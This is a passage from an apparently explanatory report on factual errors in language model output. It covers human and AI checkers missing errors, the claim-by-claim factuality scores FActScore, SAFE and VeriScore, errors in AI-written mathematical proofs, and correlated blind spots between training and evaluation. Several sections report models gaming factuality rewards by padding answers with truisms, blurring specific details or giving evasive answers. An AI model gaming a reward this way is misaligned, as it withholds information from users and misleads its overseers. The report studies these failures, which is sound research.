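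Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, examined 245 wrong answers that models gave to knowledge questions. Many replaced the correct name with another of the same kind, such as one former Japanese prime minister with another.

### What readers notice

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate model answers, concludes that fluency and citation habits strongly influence their judgements and can hide factual errors.

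Experts can also miss factual errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated model answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of made-up information. They rarely noticed false citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert saw a mistake in their own name. When the researchers gave them a list of error types to look for, specific types of made-up information were among the errors they reported most often.

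Small errors also survive careful editing. Iwamoto and colleagues at the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei sorted 234 published corrections to its articles. Of these, 200 involved a wrong word or number, such as "sales" for "operating profit" or "per barrel" for "per gallon". The researchers then planted similar errors in other articles and asked language models to find them. GPT-5.4, which could not look anything up, reached an F1 score of 52 percent. This score combines the share of errors it found with the share of the passages it flagged that were actually wrong.

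Two further difficulties seen in visual search probably affect raters as well. When people look for targets such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, they miss a larger share if the targets are rare. If the same is true of reading, raters may get worse at catching an error as training makes it less common. Radiologists are also more likely to overlook a second abnormality after finding one, an effect called satisfaction of search. A rater comparing two answers has a reason to stop early, because one clear mistake may settle the choice. Any other errors in that answer then go unrecorded.

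In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of answer length in a small experiment. They asked 24 professionals to judge a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, after planting an error in seven of the answers. People correctly judged the wrong answers 25 percent of the time when they were short, 54 percent when they were of medium length and 31 percent when they were long. They correctly judged the error-free answers 71 to 81 percent of the time.

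People did worst on the short answers, so this experiment isn't good evidence that longer answers hide more errors. The longest answer had only 150 words, and every planted error was in the conclusion, where it was easy to locate. With only seven wrong answers across three lengths, the differences may also come from the particular questions. The experiment does show that people often accept a wrong conclusion even when they are asked to judge it and have little to read.

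### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Raters can't check every claim in a long answer, so researchers have automated the checking. In the usual method, a language model splits the answer into claims, and the system retrieves evidence for each one from a fixed source or a web search. A model then labels each claim as supported or not. The share of supported claims is the answer's factual precision.

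FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. It splits biographies into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's way of extracting facts doesn't work outside biographies. SAFE (2024) instead uses a language model to write web searches for each fact, so it can handle other subjects. It also discards facts it judges irrelevant to the question, and VeriScore's developers objected that this removes many checkable claims. VeriScore (2024) keeps only verifiable claims and uses neighbouring sentences to interpret them.

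Newer methods mostly try to make claim-by-claim checking cheaper. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two. VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident of its verdict, so a false claim could pass without a search if the model confidently classifies it as true. Developers can also use factual precision as a training reward, but this creates the problem of vague claims discussed in the next section.

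The first difficulty with these scores is deciding what counts as one claim. The earlier sentence saying that Marie Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1910 scores 50 percent if each prize and its date count as one claim. If the system separates each prize from its date, three of the four claims are true and the score rises to 75 percent. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns of this effect, and in the annotation experiments of *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and models disagreed substantially about how many facts a text contained.

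A model can still split an answer into claims faithfully. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 made sense only in context. The model had missed three claims. But faithful splits can differ in how finely they divide an answer, so scores are comparable only when the same system does the splitting.

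The score also depends on how unsettled claims are counted. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found 929 claims supported and 250 false, but couldn't settle another 559, although they nearly always had web pages to consult. Factual precision is 79 percent if the unsettled claims are left out and 53 percent if they count as unsupported.

### When automatic verdicts differ from people's

Niwa and colleagues also tested how well six language models could reproduce the human labels. When given text from the page that had settled each claim, the models agreed with people on 65 to 75 percent of claims. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using only the deciding passage, and all three sets of human labels matched on 94 percent of them. The six were general-purpose models instructed to judge claims, so a finished scoring system might do better, but it might also do worse because it has to find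 the right page itself.

All six models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, although the difference was statistically significant for only three models. Averaging accuracy over all claims obscures this problem because it gives every claim the same weight. One answer in the study falsely said that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, but correctly gave 119 as the number to call. It would score 50 percent on those two claims despite getting the question wrong.

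Four of the six models became much less accurate when they saw the whole question and answer along with the claim, even though they were instructed to judge the claim alone. One of the four, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54 percent of claims as supported without this context and 93 percent with it. Human annotators had found only 53 percent supported, so with the context the model must have approved at least 85 percent of the unsupported claims. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed little.

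Even human labels depend on the instructions. *VISTA* (2025), which checks conversations claim by claim, had people relabel existing datasets. The new annotators disagreed with the original labels in 26.4 percent of the turns. In most of these cases, they judged a statement unverifiable that the original dataset had treated as verifiable.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Omissions don't lower factual precision, even if every verdict is right, because the score is an average over the claims an answer makes. An answer about a medicine could describe its uses accurately, leave out a dangerous interaction and still score 100 percent.

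Splitting an answer into separate claims can also hide a false link between true ones. Suppose an answer says that a company lost customers in April because it raised its prices in March. If a splitter turns this into one claim about the customers and one about the prices, both may be true even though the price rise didn't cause the loss. *DecMetrics* notes more generally that extracted claims can be factual yet misrepresent the original. Niwa and colleagues used a splitting method that is meant to prevent this by restoring causal and temporal relations to each claim.

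A third gap is in checking citations. A scoring system that does its own search may confirm a true claim without opening the source the answer cites. If that source doesn't support the claim, or doesn't exist, the score stays the same. A rater who takes citations as a sign of care could even prefer the answer because of the false citation.

### Documents that change while a model edits them

Models can also introduce errors into text that was correct. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated people who hand documents to a language model for repeated editing. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each document they wrote pairs of instructions, the second of which reverses the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense,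 then merges them back in order of date. A model that made no errors would return the original ledger.

Each simulation chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The researchers then compared the result with the original, using a separate program for each field. The recipe program, for example, treats 200 grams of butter and 0.2 kilograms as the same but penalises a change from 200 grams to 800.

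All 19 models lost content. By the end, they had corrupted 50 percent of it on average, and the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had corrupted about 25 percent on average. Python code was the only field in which most models preserved nearly everything. Length also mattered, as GPT-5.4 preserved 91 percent of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60 percent of documents ten times as long.

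About 80 percent of the loss came from round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points, while many other round trips were almost perfect. Someone who spot-checked a few early edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, and stronger ones mostly corrupted it. Deletions are fairly easy to detect because they shorten the document. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends word-count checks, but these would miss a wrong number in the right place. The apparent shift from conspicuous errors to subtle ones may only mean that the stronger models delete less. As with the coding models compared earlier, feedback training may not be the cause.

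AI judges had trouble with the same kind of error. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. Its ratings correlated at 0.63 with the specialised programs' scores, but at only 0.47 for documents whose length had changed by no more than a fifth. The model tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked much like the originals.

The 25 percent figure comes from a simulation and doesn't predict how often ordinary users will find their files damaged. Few people ask for an edit and then ask a model to undo it, and the simulation had no user to review or correct the work. The method also can't show which half of a round trip caused an error. It may understate some problems, because the models carried out only part of the instruction in about a sixth of the steps examined, and a partial edit is easier to reverse. Laban told IT Brew that the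 results are meant to stress-test repeated editing and "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction." The researchers call the corruption silent, but they didn't ask people to look for it, so the share a careful reader would catch is unknown.

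## Vaguer claims that score as more accurate

Factual precision counts only the claims an answer makes, so a model can raise it without getting better at recalling facts. The model can leave out claims that might be wrong, state them less specifically, or add true statements the reader doesn't need. Using factual precision as a training reward encourages all three.

### One biography, five versions

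Suppose a model writes that an invented botanist was born in Uppsala in 1817, entered university in Lund in 1836, published her first book in Stockholm in 1842 and died in Gothenburg in 1881. That makes eight claims, four about places and four about years. Suppose Lund is wrong and every year except 1842 is slightly off. Four of the eight claims are correct, so factual precision is 50 percent.

Replacing every year with "the nineteenth century" and every town with "Scandinavia" makes all eight claims true and raises factual precision to 100 percent.

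The reader's loss can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Giving the right year instead of the century narrows 100 possibilities to one, which is worth 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). If there are 200 possible towns, naming the right one is worth 7.6 bits. The original had three towns and one year right, so the rewrite removes about 30 bits of correct information. It also removes four false details, which is a benefit.

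| Version | Claims | True claims | Factual precision | Correct exact details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| Every detail blurred | 8 | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| Only "She was a botanist" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Original plus eight truisms | 16 | 12 | 75% | 4 |
| Only the wrong details blurred | 8 | 8 | 100% | 4 |

The last version is clearly the best, but factual precision can't distinguish it from the second or the third.

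Unlike the bugs and buried errors described earlier, which stayed in the output where checkers overlooked them, the false claims here are gone. But the answers become too vague to be of much use, a fault that factual precision does not measure.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried several rewards to see which ones a model would exploit. They used VeriScore to count the claims in an answer (T) and the supported claims among them (F), and combined up to three terms:

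precision = F / (T + 1)

detail = log(1 + F)

relevance = 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, otherwise 0

The total reward is precision + λ × detail + μ × relevance, where λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance.

The extra 1 in the precision term prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. "She was a botanist" scores only 0.5. Blurring still doubles the score, from 0.44 for the original biography to 0.89 for the fully blurred one. Padding also raises the score, because another true claim always increases the fraction.

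The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, so a win rate below 50 percent means GPT-4o usually picked the starting model's answer.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
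| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the trained model won only 43.5 percent of comparisons. Its answers contained more supported claims than before, so it hadn't simply cut them. The researchers suspect that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

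Adding a reward for detail lowered the win rate to 36.9 percent instead of fixing the problem. When the researchers looked at the answers, they found that true but less relevant general statements had inflated both precision and detail. In an early experiment, they had asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

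Rewarding relevance instead of detail fixed most of the problem. Precision was still 23.1 points above the starting model's, and the win rate rose to 54.4 percent. Weighting detail heavily brought the problem back, even with the relevance term in place.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of that 23.1-point gain. The model first learned to imitate answers that VeriScore had rated the most precise of ten attempts. This stage alone raised precision to 55.9 percent and cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, so selecting for precision did at first produce sparser answers.

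The study used VeriScore and AI judges for both training and evaluation, with no human evaluators. It also did not measure how specific the claims were. The evidence that answers became more general comes from reading examples, although the falling win rates are consistent with it.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Another way to stop padding is to give no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if an AI model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Adding truisms doesn't help under this rule, because the padded biography still contains four errors. But the fully blurred biography would earn a 1, and so would "She was a botanist".

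They compared this all-or-nothing reward with a continuous one based on VeriScore, using Qwen3-8B. Both reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers, from 61.9 percent to 37.5 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and 40.6 percent with the continuous one. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge assesses the general quality of answers, the continuous reward lowered the model's score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward left it almost unchanged at 53.9. They found that the continuous reward could encourage irrelevant facts and "high-level, trivially true statements".

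The all-or-nothing reward also needed a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that penalty. Their reward for a long answer was 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information and another 0.2 for formatting errors. The models learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers, which the researchers call an evasive strategy.

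The reward values help explain why. A bare answer that is certain to be right gets 0.8. A detailed answer gets 1 if every claim in it is right and 0 otherwise, so it does better on average only if its chance of being entirely right exceeds 80 percent. For a model that is right on 98 percent of claims, the detailed answer can contain at most 11 claims to meet that threshold.

The researchers tried two other ways to encourage fuller answers. One rewarded the model when an AI judge found its new answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers. The other rewarded the number of claims directly. Answers grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks.

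Partial credit may matter less than it appears from the AlpacaEval scores. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared continuous and all-or-nothing rewards on five models and found little difference between them. On Llama 3.1 8B, factual precision was 62.9 percent before training, 63.0 with the continuous reward and 62.6 with the all-or-nothing reward. A score that combines precision with the number of supported claims rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Their continuous reward included terms for detail and relevance, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues appear to have rewarded precision alone. That could explain why the continuous reward did so much worse in the earlier comparison.

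### When the vaguer answer is the honest one

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right if it says someone was born in 1817, 70 percent if it says the 1810s, and 95 percent if it says the first half of the nineteenth century. If it stated the exact year, it would be presenting a guess as a fact. A reward that always favoured the more specific answer would bring back the invented dates that developers are trying to remove.

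How sure a model should be before stating a claim depends on the stakes. If a true claim does u₁ of good and a false one does u₂ of harm, Luo and colleagues show that stating the claim is worthwhile when its probability of being true is at least u₂ / (u₁ + u₂). If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 75 percent. The most specific birth date that meets that threshold is the first half of the nineteenth century.

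Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to choose a confidence threshold that limits how often answers contain errors. A developer first picks an acceptable failure rate, say 10 percent. The system assigns a confidence score to every claim in 99 sample answers, and the developer checks which claims are true. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims, then sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. The system then deletes any claim in a new answer that scores below that threshold. If new questions resemble the sample, an edited answer has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims.

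The guarantee covers only whether the remaining claims are true. With a high enough threshold, the system meets it by deleting every claim, because an answer with no claims can't be wrong.

Deleting claims also works poorly when the answer is a single fact, such as a date of birth, because nothing would be left. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) instead makes the claim less specific, while aiming for the same kind of guarantee. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model toward high-confidence claims from the start, so the answer needs less editing afterwards. It reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion, especially when claims depend on one another. For example, if an editor deletes the sentence that introduces a theory, a later sentence about its critics may make no sense.

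Luo and colleagues train the model to make its own answers more cautious, an approach they call calibration-aware generation. They split the model's reasoning into steps and use VeriScore to find what share of each step's claims is supported. They label steps above a threshold "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening anything that depends on an unreliable step and adding nothing new. The model learns to produce both the labels and the more cautious answer, and it needs no search engine after training.

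This raised factual precision on Llama 3.1 8B from 62.9 to 70.4 percent, a much larger gain than either reward produced. When the researchers switched reliable labels to unreliable ones, the model's answers became shorter, and the opposite switch made them longer.

The best threshold was between 0.4 and 0.5, but this result depends on a score that weighs precision and helpfulness equally. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.4 suits someone who values a true claim more than they mind a false one. Someone asking about a drug dose would want a much higher threshold.

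Answers from the three Qwen models became 56 to 63 percent shorter, but their helpfulness scores fell by only 1 to 6 points. The score doesn't reflect all the information lost, because it stops rising once an answer has as many supported claims as the median answer. If the median is 20, an answer could go from 40 supported claims to 20 without losing a point. A claim that gives only the century of an event also counts as much as one that gives the year.

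### Telling caution from evasion

An honest model should become less specific only where it doesn't know enough to be exact. To test this, researchers could ask the model directly for each fact several times before training and note which facts it reliably gets right. After training, they could compare how specifically its long answers state those facts with how specifically they state the facts it didn't know.

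If the model that wrote the botanist's biography reliably knew the four correct details, an honest version would keep all four and be vague only about the others. The fully vague version keeps none of them, so it is evasive even though its factual precision is perfect.

Researchers should also ask the trained model for the exact details again. If it gives the right year when asked directly but writes "the nineteenth century" when asked for a full biography with dates, it is leaving out information it can still produce. If it can no longer give the year, training may have damaged its ability to recall it.

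Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a similar check on short factual questions from the PopQA benchmark. Their trained model declined to answer 55 percent of the questions and correctly answered 18 percent of the full set. When they made it answer every question, it got 20.6 percent right, about the same as before training. It could therefore have correctly answered only about 5 percent of the questions it declined, which is good evidence of honest caution.

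The evidence from long answers is more mixed. Wang, Yang and colleagues published claim counts for Qwen3-4B, which can be combined with its accuracy to give the number of true and false claims per answer. They used LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, and a set of biographies. One version of the reward checked only the final answer, and the other checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

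| Questions | Model | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Before training | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | Trained, final answer checked | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| LongFact | Trained, summary checked | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Biographies | Before training | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies | Trained, final answer checked | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Biographies | Trained, summary checked | 6.1 | 1.9 |

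On LongFact, where the model was already right about 90 percent of the time, its answers each contained between six and ten fewer true claims and two fewer false ones after training. That looks more like evasion than caution, although some of the dropped claims may have been unnecessary. On biographies, where most of the model's claims had been false, the version trained with summaries made about ten fewer false claims and slightly more true ones. Each result comes from only 100 questions, and the counts don't show whether the remaining claims were as specific as before.

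In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar test of knowledge into the reward. They asked the starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and made a checklist of the important true ones. The new model earned a reward for covering the checklist and another for making claims that a separate model judged likely to be true.

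When they used only the second of these factual rewards, precision on biographies rose from 46.8 to 69.6 percent. But recall, which measures how much correct information an answer contains, fell from 0.661 to 0.369 on a set of questions based on Wikipedia. With both rewards, precision still reached 61.2 percent and recall rose slightly to 0.681. Both models began with the same knowledge, so gaps in the starting model's knowledge can't explain the drop to 0.369.

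Recall didn't fall on the other two benchmarks, LongFact and Factory. But an AI judge preferred the model trained only for truthfulness over the starting model in 37 percent of comparisons on LongFact and 15 percent on Factory. As in the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, counting supported claims did not capture whatever made the answers worse.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how cautious a model is. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, only half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model didn't identify any of the unanswerable questions. A test for honest caution should therefore include prompts that don't ask the model to express doubt.

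## Unsupported steps in mathematical proofs

The steps of a proof depend on one another, so a single unsupported step can leave the conclusion unproven, even if the conclusion is true. This differs from a biography, where one false date does not affect the others.

### A right answer from a wrong proof

Suppose a problem asks for every positive whole number n that divides 2ⁿ − 1, and a model writes:

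> By Fermat's little theorem, 2ⁿ and 2 have the same remainder on division by n, so n divides 2ⁿ − 2. It also divides 2ⁿ − 1. The difference between these numbers is 1, so n divides 1. The only solution is n = 1.

The answer is right, but the first sentence has a gap. It uses Fermat's little theorem, which applies when n is prime, but the problem allows any positive whole number. For example, 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, not 2. A rater who tries a few small numbers probably won't notice, because only odd values of n matter (2ⁿ − 1 is odd) and the claim holds for 3, 5 and 7.

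Closing the gap takes a new idea. If n is greater than 1, let p be its smallest prime factor, and let d be the smallest positive exponent for which 2ᵈ has remainder 1 on division by p. Then d must divide n. It must also divide p − 1, by Fermat's theorem, which does apply to p. Any prime factor of d would therefore be a factor of n smaller than p, and n has none. So d is 1, and p must divide 2¹ − 1 = 1, which is impossible.

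The shortcut gives a wrong answer on a similar problem. If n must divide 2ⁿ + 1 instead, the same first sentence implies that n divides 3, so the only solutions would be 1 and 3. But 9 also works, because 2⁹ + 1 = 513 = 9 × 57. A reward for correct final answers would give a proof with the faulty step full marks on the first problem and none on the second, so whether training encourages the mistake depends on which problems the developer chose.

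An unsupported step can be as short as a reversed inequality. For example, a proof that a quantity is below 10 might show that it is more than 8 instead of less than 8, which doesn't support the conclusion. A proof can also miss a case. Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 but loses the solution x = 0. If the question asked only for positive solutions, the final answer would still be correct.

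### From final answers to whole proofs

A simple program can compare final answers, but this check accepts solutions like the one above, as in the FAPO study described earlier. It also can't grade proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues had people grade models' full written solutions to USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the models of early 2025 did badly. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the contest's time limits, and former medalists graded them. The score was OpenAI's own claim, and nobody had independently confirmed it when the article appeared.

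Grading is easier for olympiad problems, which have known solutions, than for research problems, which often don't. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported the outcome in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI tried all ten problems, and its write-up, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), says that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review."

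By that autumn, OpenAI was announcing solutions to famous open problems. It had expanded its tests on such problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

### Training with a proof verifier

To reward proofs during training, developers need a verifier that can read far more of them than experts can. They can train a language model for this job on proofs that experts have scored, then use its scores to reward a model that writes proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach with DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. A good verifier would give the solution above a low score because n need not be prime.

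A verifier can also give the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose experts and the verifier both score that solution zero, but the verifier does so on the false ground that 1 doesn't divide 2¹ − 1. If training compares only the scores, this objection gets the same reward as the correct one. The verifier may then learn to report faults that don't exist, and a model that revises its proofs in response will change steps that were already correct. DeepSeek therefore also checked whether the faults its verifier listed were real.

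Checking the objections matters more when a developer runs the verifier several times. Suppose the verifier finds a particular gap in 30 percent of readings and wrongly objects to a correct proof in 5 percent. If the developer rejects any proof that draws at least one objection in eight readings, the verifier catches the gap 94 percent of the time, but 34 percent of correct proofs are also rejected. Checking each objection before acting on it removes many of those false rejections.

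Repeated readings don't help with gaps that the verifier misses every time. The 94 percent figure assumes that the eight readings fail independently. A verifier that has never learned that Fermat's theorem requires a prime will miss the gap all eight times, and a proof containing it will earn full reward. According to the earlier calculations, such proofs will become more common on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

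### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A computer checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already established. Fermat's theorem in Lean requires the number to be prime, so the faulty solution wouldn't pass. But Lean lets an author mark a missing proof with the word "sorry" or add new axioms, so a reader has to confirm that the code does neither.

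Code that passes this check proves the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. If a translator added the condition that n is prime, the argument from Fermat's theorem would become valid, but it would prove only that no prime p divides 2ᵖ − 1, which is much weaker than the intended statement.

A written proof may be wrong even when the statement it tries to prove is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean confirmed the theorem, but anyone who took that as confirmation of the written proof would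 have accepted a false factorisation.

They found similar mismatches in a much longer proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. A second estimate, for the pressure, differs from its Lean counterpart in both statement and argument.

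Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof is correct, not that the proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he believes the code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is established, but the paper still needs the same review as any other.

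The researchers also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve. This result covers every text that someone could write, so it doesn't show how often translations of actual proofs go wrong.

Lean can't show that a result is new. After OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, experts spent days reading the accompanying paper of nearly 250 pages. They told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without citing it properly.

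### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, an audit of an earlier OpenAI proof found and repaired a reversed condition. A condition is reversed if, for example, a proof requires a number to be at least some limit when the argument works only if the number is at most that limit. Readers can easily miss this mistake because the right quantities all appear in the right place.

A much larger test followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had produced them in an evaluation covering about 4,000 problems. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of one sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, describing the changes as repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one updated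 citation. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that several of the papers had mistakes that invalidated their results.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total. That figure includes only problems found within about a day, so it is a poor guide to how many remain. Counting manuscripts can also mislead because a single error caused three of the withdrawals. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects there are more errors to find.

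About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, considered seven relevant, and found only one formally verified.

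Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while a later Infobae article credits outside experts. Either way, OpenAI did not catch the error before publication. It may not have checked every manuscript thoroughly, since Fakti also cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were published without full verification.

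No published evidence shows that feedback from raters produced these errors. Outsiders can't compare the model's proofs from before and after feedback training because OpenAI hasn't released the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts either, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to check because they are hard to read. Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

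The later Infobae article still reports three withdrawals. In it, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, says he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean version, which are more than half of the total. The repository keeps a public record of corrections and withdrawals.

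On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. The third is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI has withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it.

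## When training and evaluation share the same blind spots

If developers evaluate a trained model with a checker that misses the same errors as the one used in training, they don't count those errors and the improvement looks larger than it is. For example, the training in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment would have looked like a clear success without the official tests.

### How evaluations come to resemble training

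A developer who has recruited and instructed raters for training can easily use them again for evaluation. OpenAI did this when contractors from its training team counted InstructGPT's made-up facts. Hiring new people removes the quirks of individual raters, but people with the same instructions and time limit will probably skip the same checks. If raters have three minutes per answer and nobody tells them to look up dates, both groups will usually miss a wrong date. Giving the original raters an hour per answer and a search engine might reveal more errors than replacing them.

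AI judges raise the same problem. A developer might train a model on one judge's approval and evaluate it with another judge from the same company. The two judges may have learned from much the same text and feedback, so they may accept the same mistakes.

A developer can also use one metric as both the reward and the final score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded a model for a high VeriScore and then used VeriScore to measure its factual precision. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, so they built a version that takes less than five seconds and kept the original for evaluation. They call this "partial evidence" that the model had not simply overfitted to one version of the metric.

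The evidence is partial because the fast version mostly runs the same steps in parallel. If the search finds a page with a wrong date, both versions may accept it. The separate GPT-4o comparisons were a better guard against the padding described earlier.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of wrong outputs and another misses a share m₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of wrong outputs that both miss is

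m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁m₂ is the share of errors that two independent checkers would both miss, and the rest of the joint miss rate comes from the correlation ρ. If each checker misses 30 percent of errors, both miss 9 percent when ρ is 0 and 19.5 percent when ρ is 0.5.

An evaluation has to find the errors that got past the training checker. If ρ is 0, the evaluator misses 30 percent of those errors, the same share it misses of any other errors. If ρ is 0.5, it misses 65 percent of them (19.5 / 30).

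Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and the checker used in training misses 60 of them. If training removes the other 140 and changes nothing else, the true error rate falls to 6 percent. The table shows what an evaluator that missed 30 percent of the original errors would find after training.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors the evaluator catches | Measured error rate | Rate after correction |
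|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 of 60 | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 21 of 60 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% |

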